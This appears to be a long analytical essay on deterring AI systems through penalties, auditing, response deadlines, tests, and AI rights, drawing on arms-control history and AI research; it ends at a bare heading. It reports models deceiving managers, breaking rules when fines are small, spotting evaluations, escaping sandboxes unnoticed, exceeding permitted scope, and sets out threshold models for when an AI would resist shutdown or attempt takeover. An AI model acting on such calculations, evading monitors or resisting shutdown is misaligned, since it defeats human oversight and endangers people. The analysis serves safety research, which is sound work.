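The sanctions open to humans include taking away an AI's resources, shutting it down, retraining it and refusing to trust it again. Losing resources would probably matter to any AI with ambitious long-term goals, since almost all such goals require computing power or money. It would matter much less to an AI that only wants to finish today's task. Shutdown would matter to an AI that wants to go on existing, or that thinks nobody else will pursue its goals. An AI that cares only about its goals being achieved might accept shutdown if a copy were still pursuing them elsewhere. Retraining could be worse than shutdown for such an AI, because the retrained version might work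 against its original goals. Loss of trust would deprive an AI of whatever it hoped to obtain from humans later.

Asking the AI which penalties it minds would be a poor way to find out, because it could pretend to dread one that it doesn't care about. What it gives up to avoid a penalty would be better evidence, although a superintelligence could fake that too if the sacrifice were small compared with G.

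Some AIs may keep agreements without the prospect of punishment, because they value honesty or because training gave them a strong habit of following rules. Humans would not need to threaten such an AI with a penalty if they could recognise it.

### Experiments with penalties and detection

Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise research on human offenders as finding that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment. Becker's condition already favours certainty slightly when a caught violator loses its gain, because a higher p makes both that loss and the penalty more likely. People may also ignore punishments that seem remote. A superintelligence might not do the same, so the human evidence is only a rough guide.

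In an early study of the question in language models, in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform. It made an illegal trade on an inside tip, then hid the reason from its manager. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made the deception rarer but did not end it. The researchers also varied the risk of exposure they described to the model, and later studies have taken this idea much further.

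In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of purchasing assistant at an imaginary company. A state regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others described a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit, or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. Since the company would keep its saving even if fined, a pure cost-benefit calculation favours compliance under the $2,400 fine only if an audit is certain, under the $4,800 fine if the chance of an audit is at least 50%, and under the $7,200 fine if it is at least 33%.

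When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small, unlikely fine reduced compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. Gemini returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but these drops are large.

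News of enforcement also had a strong effect. With a small fine and a more neutral description of the regulation, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when the prompt mentioned that another company had paid a fine. With the same small fine and neutral description, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less.

The fine in this experiment fell on the company, and the prompt told the assistant to keep costs down. The results therefore mainly show how models weigh their employer's costs, and provide little evidence about whether an AI would fear a loss of its own. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the prompt for models like Gemini. That may work for a purchasing assistant, but humans can't deter a superintelligence with a penalty they keep secret from it.

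Hyland-Wood and colleagues imposed sanctions on the AI agents themselves. They built a simulated town whose inhabitants, all driven by Grok models, could steal, punch people and set fire to buildings. Every action was a signed entry in a shared record. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, the record proved 92% of their reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs.

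In that study, punishment had no visible effect on the agents who received it. One agent committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also retaliated against the agents who had reported them. The researchers had prompted the main offender to stir up conflict, so the result may show only that a threat does not override an instruction. It still illustrates that near-certain proof does little to deter an agent that gives the penalty no weight.

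Recording actions without enforcing any rules left crime at its usual level, while software that blocked forbidden actions kept it at zero, stopping 341 attempts over 18 runs. Two of the researchers designed the recording protocol, although they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

In another test, the organisation running the system cheated. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against those agents, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. Its own agents had no chance of being punished for a crime (p was zero), while everyone else was so likely to be punished when innocent (q) that good behaviour was nearly pointless. A record that each organisation checked for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions.

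### When the AI can tell whether anyone is checking

So far p has been the same for every action, but an AI that can tell audited settings from unaudited ones has a different p for each. Suppose auditors examine half of all settings and catch every breach in them. An AI that can't tell the halves apart faces a p of 0.5, and a penalty equal to its gain deters it. If it guesses correctly 90% of the time, p falls to 0.1 in the settings that look unaudited, and the penalty there must be nine times the gain. At 99% accuracy, the penalty must be 99 times the gain. If the AI is never wrong, no penalty deters it in the unaudited half, even though auditors still examine half of all settings.

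Current models often consider this possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. This figure does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because all of those runs were tests. If the model were equally suspicious in real use, it would behave as if p were high everywhere, which would help deterrence, but if it were suspicious only in tests, it could limit its good behavior to them. Researchers would need the same figure for ordinary use to distinguish these cases.

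They would also need to know how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states. The auditing system judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

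Models have also become better at avoiding detection when they try. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes tests in which researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly guarded sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It was tested with its safeguards off and refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening faster than they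 had expected.

After-the-fact audits have an advantage over tests here. A test has to look like real life, and a capable AI may notice the difference. If auditors draw a random sample of real conduct only afterwards, the AI can't tell when it acts which actions they will check, so p is the same for every recorded action. For actions that leave no record, p stays close to zero.

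## Why detection must leave time to respond

An audit deters nothing if auditors find breaches too late for anyone to act, even if they find every recorded one. For example, an AI might copy itself to machines it has secretly rented, then use them to set up further copies in places nobody can trace. Shutting down the rented machines would then achieve little.

Any response takes four steps. The log must record the breach, auditors must detect it, somebody must judge who is responsible, and somebody must act on the judgment. Together these make up the response time, which has to be shorter than the time the violation needs to become irreversible:

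record + detect + judge + act < time from violation to irreversible result

In the following example, the auditors read every entry and never miss a breach. The AI needs six days to spread its copies beyond reach.

| Step | Time it takes | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| A witness receives the log entry | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Auditors find the breach | 23 hours | 1 day |
| A panel hears both sides and rules against the AI | 10 days | 11 days |
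| Engineers cut off the rented machines | 3 days | 14 days |

The AI is out of reach eight days before the engineers finish. Judging and acting would take 13 days even if auditors found the breach instantly, so better auditing can't make the response fast enough. In the condition for deterrence, p is the chance that auditors prove the breach in time for a penalty, so here p is zero although detection is certain. If the panel ruled within a day in three cases out of ten, p would rise to 0.3. A penalty of about 2.3 times the gain would then be enough to deter an AI that loses its gain when caught in time.

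The deadline for detecting a violation depends on what humans want from the response. A murder can't be undone, but the prospect of prison can still deter it, because the murderer can usually still be punished years later. Similarly, an AI can't take back a secret it has leaked, but humans can still punish it if they control its computers. For deterrence, then, humans must detect the violation while they can still punish the violator. If they want to stop or undo the harm, they usually have less time.

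An AI can also shorten the time humans have to respond by preparing before it breaks the agreement. It could open accounts, write software and look for hiding places without violating any term, and only then rent the machines. Humans should therefore estimate their deadline assuming that everything except the rental is ready.

### What happens after detection

Arms-control experts faced this problem decades before AI agreements became a concern. Around 1960, they mostly debated how to detect violations, such as secret nuclear tests. Iklé (1960), an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a country unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1961. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question,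 "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article's central claim that even very likely detection won't deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

A superintelligence might be able to discourage a penalty by warning that hospitals depend on its services, circumvent one by moving its money beforehand, and absorb one by owning so many machines that losing 500 hardly matters. A slow response gives it more time to do each of these.

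Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, because the injured country might need good relations with the violator for other plans, and because people around the world would soon forget the violation. He doubted that sanctions would work without military measures.

*Restorative measures* return the injured country to the military position it would have had without the agreement. If a treaty limits two countries to 100 missiles each and one secretly builds 20 more, the other might build 20 of its own. The cheat therefore risks nothing by trying and gains if nobody notices, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the notation used for deterrence, the further penalty S is zero, so a breach is worth (1 − p)G on average, which is positive unless proof is certain.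 Restoration also takes time, so if the injured country needs three years to build its missiles, the cheat has a lead for three years.

*Punitive measures* leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé had in mind a lasting military build-up by the injured country, which would take the violation as a sign of aggressive intent. The violator would have to weigh its short-term gain against a long-term decline in its position. But the injured country would have to pay for the build-up and accept a greater risk of an arms race.

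Under an agreement with an AI, taking back the 500 rented machines would be restorative. Humans could also punish the AI by withdrawing computing power they had promised it, but they would then lose whatever useful work it did with that power, so the AI might doubt that they would carry out the punishment.

Roberts examined whether Iklé's pessimism still held after forty years. By 2001, governments had many more ways to respond. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many treaties had their own bodies for handling suspected violations, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for breaches of the main ones. Even so, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. Nearly a decade of pressure on Iraq and North Korea had not settled either case. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed despite fundamental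 changes in its context.

Part of Roberts's explanation is that countries have little reason to help punish a breach that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. America's allies also often doubted its evidence, though Roberts suspects some found it more convenient to argue about it than to join in a punishment. A tamper-evident log that anyone can check could shorten honest arguments about evidence, but it would do little to persuade governments that prefer not to act.

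Judging quickly is also risky. In 2003, the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq over alleged banned weapons, and investigators later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of them.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes a proven violation that met a late and weak response. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. Such a defence would need very large radars, which took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and which it could not hide from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of each country, facing outward. If one country broke this rule, the other would have years of warning before the defence worked.

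In July 1983, American intelligence discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast. Soviet negotiators said it was for tracking objects in space. Later they offered to stop work if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and Britain, and then proposed to turn the site into an international space centre. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in October 1989, more than six years after the discovery. Analysts thought construction had begun in 1981 or 1982, so at the usual pace the radar would have been ready between 1986 and 1989.

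The American government insisted throughout that the radar must come down, but it threatened few consequences. In 1986, President Reagan responded to Soviet violations mainly by continuing existing weapons programmes, and took no measure aimed specifically at Krasnoyarsk. In March 1987, his government called compliance with past agreements essential for any future ones, but nine months later it signed a new missile treaty with the Soviet Union.

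Former Soviet officials say that their government knew the radar broke the treaty but doubted that the United States would consider it more than a technical violation. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leaders expected a response they could accept, so the likelihood of detection did not deter them. American negotiators had also miscalculated, thinking an illegal radar very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect one.

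Koch and colleagues still count the case as a success, since the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. They credit American persistence and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. But the United States could persist only because the violation was slow and one radar would not have defended the whole country. Six years of complaints would be too slow a response to an AI that could escape within days.

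The researchers examined three other cases, in Germany, Iraq and North Korea, and found that deterrence had failed in all of them. But they chose cases in which somebody had broken an agreement, so their study can't be used to estimate how often deterrence succeeds. They recommend that governments identify likely violations and decide on possible responses before signing. Doing the same for an AI would shorten the time needed to judge and act, and would give the AI clearer notice of what to expect.

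### A time limit in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has included timing in its formal aims since the early 1970s. Its standard agreement with governments aims for "timely detection" if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and aims to deter such diversion "by the risk of early detection". The current IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) still treats early detection as a deterrent, though it describes the level of deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify.

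The IAEA bases its timing on *conversion time*, an estimate of how long a country would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. The estimate assumes the country has already prepared everything else. It leaves out transport and final assembly, so the full process would take somewhat longer.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Directly usable | 7–10 days or 1–3 weeks, depending on its form | 1 month |
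| Directly usable, but still inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Not directly usable | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are in the 2022 glossary. The goals come from an earlier edition, which Cochran (2005) reproduces in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That edition allowed longer goals for countries where the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The one-month goal still applies to highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA reminded Iran in a letter of 30 July 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

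Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days but is puzzled that the goal is a month. If inspectors come every 30 days, a country that starts just after they leave could finish nearly three weeks before they return. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

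Unpredictable inspections would help somewhat. With a one-in-thirty chance of an inspection every day, a violator could never be sure of avoiding one, but the chance of at least one inspection in any ten days would be only 29%. More frequent inspections would help more. With ten days available and a response that takes six, inspectors would have to come at least every four days.

Cochran's other criticism is that the response alone takes longer than ten days. If he is right, no inspection schedule is frequent enough. He considers both the conversion time and the one-month goal far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a country from making a weapon. In his view, the IAEA's staff would not even have time to report to its governing board and have the board report to the Security Council.

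The one-month goal may still have some deterrent value. Few countries would have completed every preparation, and a country that has built one weapon is still exposed to sanctions or attack, so it could suffer serious consequences even if it is detected late. This argument is much weaker for a violator that expects to be safe from punishment once it succeeds.

The 2022 glossary also mentions targets that combine probability and time, such as a required chance of detecting a diversion within a set period. An agreement with an AI could use similar targets, for example a 95% chance of detecting an unapproved copy within an hour. The parties would also need a time limit for responding after a detection.

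Verification can be delayed for months, as it was in Iran in 2025. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. By November, after five months without access, the IAEA's Director General was calling a check of Iran's enriched uranium "long overdue".

The board needed a second resolution to report the breach to the Security Council, and passed it on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the first (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Murphy thinks the Council is unlikely to take concrete action, because Russia and China are allies of Iran and can veto it.

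The bombing came much sooner than any decision by the Council could have, and it destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants. But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from mid-November, 17 months after the bombing began. The agency still did not know the exact location of a plant that Iran had declared the day before the attack, or whether it contained nuclear material. A fast and forceful response can therefore end the monitoring that later responses would need.

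### Reporting deadlines in AI law

Some AI laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours.

In both states, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so it doesn't limit how long detection may take. It also doesn't require anyone to reach a judgment or stop the AI by a certain time. Legislators wrote these rules to keep governments informed about human companies, not to deter a superintelligence, but they indicate what lawmakers currently regard as prompt.

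AI agents can do a lot within these periods. An agent that takes one action per second takes about 259,000 in 72 hours and 1.3 million in 15 days. Claude Mythos Preview weakened the signature scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, and Claude factored RSA-896 in ten days. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, the agents exceeded their permitted scope for three days before an alarm revealed it. A developer that discovered similar behavior after three days and used all the time allowed would report to New York on the sixth day and, if nobody was in imminent danger, to California on the eighteenth.

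The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. It controlled the machines and did not first have to establish who was to blame. An agreement with an AI could likewise let humans suspend its activities on reasonable suspicion and judge the case afterwards, as police can arrest a suspect before a trial. In the example with the six-day deadline, engineers who acted without waiting for the panel would finish after four days instead of fourteen.

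But false alarms, like those in the *Hearsay* experiment, would then interrupt honest work. Humans would need a very accurate monitor or have to reserve suspension for the most dangerous kinds of action.

The time available to respond depends on the breach. Secretly building a data centre would take an AI many months, so even a 15-day report could arrive in time. But copying a one-terabyte model over a connection that carries ten gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. No panel could hear both sides in that time, so humans would have to rely on software that stops the transfer automatically, or on a slower connection.

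## Deterring a violator that could win outright

Software that blocks a suspicious transfer is useful only until the AI gains control of that software. Penalties have the same weakness, because somebody must still have the power to impose them after the breach. If an AI seized the world's data centres and weapons in one operation, the auditors might have a perfect record of how it did so but could no longer act on it, so they could penalise only an attempt that failed.

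### The odds at which an attempt pays

A simple model shows how this limits deterrence. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth C to the AI, that total control would be worth V, and that a decisive action succeeds with probability w. If the action fails, humans prove the attempt and punish it with probability p, and the AI loses S. If it fails and nobody proves it, the AI still has C.

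An AI that complies gets C. An AI that makes the attempt gets, on average,

wV + (1 − w)(C − pS)

Compliance is at least as good when

(1 − w)pS ≥ w(V − C)

The left side is the expected penalty, which now applies only if the attempt fails. The right side is the expected gain from winning. Solving for w gives the highest chance of success at which compliance still pays:

w* = pS / (pS + V − C)

Suppose the agreement gives the AI 1% of what total control would be worth to it, and humans can take away at most that 1%. If they are certain to punish a failed attempt, w*, the chance of winning above which the AI would try to take control, is 1%. If they have an even chance of punishing it, w* is about 0.5%. An AI that thinks it has a 2% chance of winning would make the attempt in both cases. But if the AI values its share at 90% of total control, and humans are certain to take that share away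 after a failure, it complies unless its chance of winning is above 90%.

| Value of complying, as a share of total control (C/V) | Threshold if p = 1 | Threshold if p = 0.5 | Threshold if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% |

In every row, the penalty is the loss of everything the AI gains by complying, so S equals C.

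Better logs and audits raise p, which moves the AI left within a row, at most to the first column, where punishment is certain. In the top row, going from an even chance of punishment to certainty raises the threshold from 0.5% to 1%. Keeping p at one half and raising the value of compliance from 1% to 10% raises the threshold from 0.5% to 5.3%. A failed takeover, such as an attempt to seize the power grid, would also often be obvious without a tamper-evident log, so p may be fairly high without one. Logs would matter more for an attempt that the AI quietly abandoned halfway. They would matter most if somebody read them fast enough to catch the preparations, but that would lower w rather than raise p.

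A share's value to an AI can differ greatly from its size. If the value an AI gets from resources grows with their square root, 1% of the world's resources is worth 10% as much to it as total control, and the threshold when punishment is certain is 10% instead of 1%. An AI with a limited task might be nearly satisfied with 1%, while an AI that wants as much computation as possible would value every additional unit equally.

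### Whether an AI could win outright

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The main reason to expect such an advantage is that a small lead may grow. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses this possibility in the rivalry between the United States and China. The first project to automate AI research could use each improvement to speed up the next, then turn its lead in AI into an economic and finally a military one. A superintelligence working for itself might gain an advantage in the same way.

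Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to outright victory. Delaney points out that governments can keep their nuclear command systems off any network, and that an attempt to disable every missile at once, for example with tiny drones, would probably miss some and might leave dozens of warheads. Patell and Guest (2026), who also write about states, add in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an advantage is decisive only if its holder can keep the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once.

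It is less clear how far nuclear weapons would deter an AI. It has no cities to protect, but it needs chips and electricity. According to Delaney, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set a country's AI development back by years. Humans would suffer terribly from the same explosions, so the AI might doubt that humans would set them off. Humans would also need to know that a takeover was under way, and an AI that gained control by persuading officials and buying companies might never give them a clear moment to retaliate.

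In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason to expect slow change. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, an AI would have to gain influence through many slow and contested steps, and its chance of winning by any single move might stay small for years. The argument is strongest for effects that depend on people choosing to adopt AI. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, but an AI that breaks into the hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for those changes.

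Nobody can measure w, the probability that the AI would win outright, and informed people could reasonably put it anywhere from well under 1% to above 90% for a superintelligence. That range is much wider than any difference a better audit could make. The AI will also act on its own estimate of w. An AI that overestimates its chances may attempt a takeover that is bound to fail and do great damage in the attempt.

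Past compliance is weak evidence of what an AI will do once w has risen. With a threshold of 1%, an AI keeps every term while its chance of winning is 0.1%, but not once that chance reaches 5%. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the related argument that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, yet the methods must work the first time on one that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to correct a failure. Deterrence has the same problem, since humans could adjust fines after observing many small breaches but can't learn the right penalty for a successful takeover by trial and error.

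They can try to lower w directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks the central difficulty is that an advanced AI could use strategies that humans could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. Checking a sample of actions, like checking a sample of log entries, is a weak defence if the AI needs only a few actions to succeed.

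Carlsmith expects that blocking superhuman strategies would require help of superhuman quality from AIs that humans can trust. He considers it extremely dicey to rely on AIs they can't trust, since those might collude with the AI they are supposed to watch. He adds that partial success still helps, but in the model this is true only near the threshold. Security work that cuts an AI's chance of winning from 20% to 8% changes its decision if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 1%.

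### Openings that might be tests

Humans could also make the AI unsure whether an apparent chance to take over is real. Suppose they stage 99 false openings for every real one, and an attempt at a real one would succeed half the time. An AI that can't tell them apart has only a 0.5% chance of winning per attempt, so it would comply even if a 1% chance were enough for it to break the agreement. This protection weakens quickly if the AI gets better at spotting fakes. If it classifies 99% of real openings and 99% of false ones correctly, half of those that look real are real, and acting only on those gives it a 25% chance of winning per attempt.

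*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a developer who cannot punish an AI and can only decide whether to deploy it. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with the developer's, gains R if it takes the bad action once deployed, loses 1 if it takes the good action, and gets nothing if the developer never deploys it. If it can recognise tests, it behaves well in all of them and badly afterwards, so the tests do not reveal that it is misaligned.

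The developer therefore runs N tests that look exactly like the real task and erases the AI's memory after each. The AI can't make its behaviour depend on which episode it is in, so it has to choose a single probability g of acting well in all of them. If the developer deploys it only after a perfect record, its average payoff is

gᴺ[R(1 − g) − g]

This is greatest when g = R/(R + 1) × N/(N + 1). With R at 9 and nine tests, the AI acts well 81% of the time. It has a 15% chance of passing all nine tests, and if it passes, it takes the bad action in the real task 19% of the time. The chance that it gets deployed and then misbehaves is therefore just under 3%, compared with 100% if it could recognise the tests.

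Testing works through two effects, which Chen and colleagues call *screening* and *disciplining*. Screening occurs when misaligned AIs give themselves away in a test, as some do. Disciplining occurs when those that pass still behave better because they think they may be in another test. Disciplining has a limit of R/(R + 1), or 90% in the example, because no AI will act well so often that deployment becomes worthless to it.

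An AI that behaves well 90% of the time is no use if it takes over the other 10% of the time. Suppose the developer gains G if the AI takes the good action and loses 1 if it takes the bad one. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the chance of good behaviour is at least 1/(G + 1). If a takeover would do a million times as much harm as the task does good, the developer must be 99.9999% sure that the AI will behave well. In such cases, the tests are mainly useful for finding misaligned AIs and refusing to deploy them.

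With enough tests, screening can become as accurate as the developer likes. Chen and colleagues show that this holds even if the developer can't commit to a policy in advance. It also holds if the AI gets partial clues about whether it is in a test, provided that the developer can commit. But the developer must be able to reset the AI's memory and build a convincing copy of the real situation. A fake opportunity to seize the world would have to simulate people, markets and armies convincingly, and current models already often consider that they might be in a test. A superintelligence outside human control would also not submit to a memory reset.

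False openings may also make it harder to offer the AI a good deal. Carlsmith observes that an AI accustomed to fake data and staged temptations may not believe a genuine promise. If it thinks humans will honour an offer only half the time, the offer is worth half as much to it, which lowers C. He suggests keeping one channel of communication that nobody uses to deceive the AI.

### Giving the AI more to lose

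An AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway has little reason to comply. In the model, both C and S are then close to zero, so the threshold is too, and even a tiny chance of winning is worth taking. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts misaligned AIs in this position. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer will want to replace an AI that pursues its own goals with a more obedient one. Threatening further penalties does little more to deter it.

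Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. These payoffs are assumptions, but any others ranked in the same order would also lead both sides to attack.

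Salib and Goldstein find that a right not to be deleted is a fragile remedy. In one version, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers obedience to a war worth 1,000 to it, and humans prefer the arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack yields a total of 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, because the AI needs more than 1,000, which leaves humans with less than 3,000. The AI may also doubt that humans will respect the right once it becomes inconvenient.

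They propose instead to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to take over the world would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI supplies a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In their example, each trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

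This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but with a strong enough discount, no number of trades would be enough. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. The comparison also treats victory as a single prize of 5,000, whereas an AI that won could keep using the world's resources for as long as it lasted.

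Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than any human, but every chip it used to control a repair robot would be one fewer for finding primes, so it might pay people to do the repairs. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the AI is limited by something humans also consume, such as energy, because it would then do better to take the energy and let humans starve.

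Even an AI that could probably win might prefer to trade. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting and would accept any peaceful division that gives it more. The threshold model gives the same answer when punishment is certain and takes away everything the AI had. Complying is then at least as good as violating whenever C ≥ wV, and here wV is half of 80%, or 40%.

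Lowering V therefore helps as well. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. If the system halved what the AI could gain by winning, the threshold would double, from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%. The threat could still work after a successful takeover, unless the AI disabled the system first. If V fell below C, the AI would comply even if it were certain to win.

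Rights could backfire by letting an AI buy the means to win. If punishment is certain, an AI that values its share at 30% of total control is deterred while its chance of winning is 20%, but not if it spends its earnings on raising that chance to 40%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold any right to improve or copy itself without oversight, and any broad right to privacy. They would attach duties to the rights it does get, possibly including a duty to log what it uses its computing power for. The penalty for a breach would depend on how far it helped the AI towards ungovernable power, not on the harm already done. Logs and fines are much better suited to enforcing these duties than to punishing a takeover, because they would catch small steps while the AI's chance of winning is still low.

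*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that the main reason for a superintelligence to take over is that humans can turn it off. It proposes giving AIs legal personhood and inalienable ownership of their own weights and the computers they need. This would make the agreement worth more to the AI, but it would also remove the most important thing that humans could lawfully take away. Suppose the agreement is worth half as much to the AI as total control, and punishment after a failed takeover is certain. If humans can take away all of the agreement's value, the AI gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 50%. If they can take only a fifth, that threshold falls to about 17%. An AI that no longer feared shutdown might still want more resources.

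*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights would make a shutdown illegal by pointing out that human rights often conflict and that courts settle these conflicts by balancing them. It also argues that granting rights to AIs may be the only way to make mandatory off-switches stable. In the model's terms, this keeps both C and S high. However, due process before a shutdown could take longer than a fast violation.

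### What a strong AI would charge

Carlsmith questions whether rewarding cooperation would work on a sufficiently dominant AI, since it could get any reward humans might offer, and more, by taking control. He compares this to paying Bob for his help, where the offer matters only if Bob can't easily steal the money or is at least somewhat unwilling to.

In the model, w is the probability that an AI's attempt to take total control succeeds. If humans are certain to take everything away after a failed attempt, then to deter an attempt they must offer the AI a share worth at least w times the value of total control.

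| AI's chance of winning | Share needed if value grows in step with resources | Share needed if value grows with their square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 100% | Everything | Everything |

Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about AIs, or parts of an AI's motivation, that small amounts of resources can largely satisfy. The table shows that this helps a great deal when the AI is weak but hardly at all when it is nearly sure to win. He thinks such offers are most promising for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. For a superintelligence, he thinks humans will probably need a mature science of shaping what AIs want, so that human safety does not depend on offering the AI more than it could get by taking over.

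Humans might try to save money by threatening the AI with something worse than losing its share, such as retraining it to work against its old goals. If the AI stood to lose ten times what the agreement is worth in a failed attempt, the threshold in the first example would rise from 1% to about 9%. Carlsmith opposes such threats because AIs may deserve moral consideration, and because a world in which powerful agents commit themselves to harming what others value could become extremely bad for everyone, including humans. He is more open to withholding benefits, which he compares to no longer paying a plumber who tried to steal from you, as opposed to hurting him. If humans only withhold benefits, S can't exceed C, so they can increase the penalty only by making the agreement more generous.

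### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

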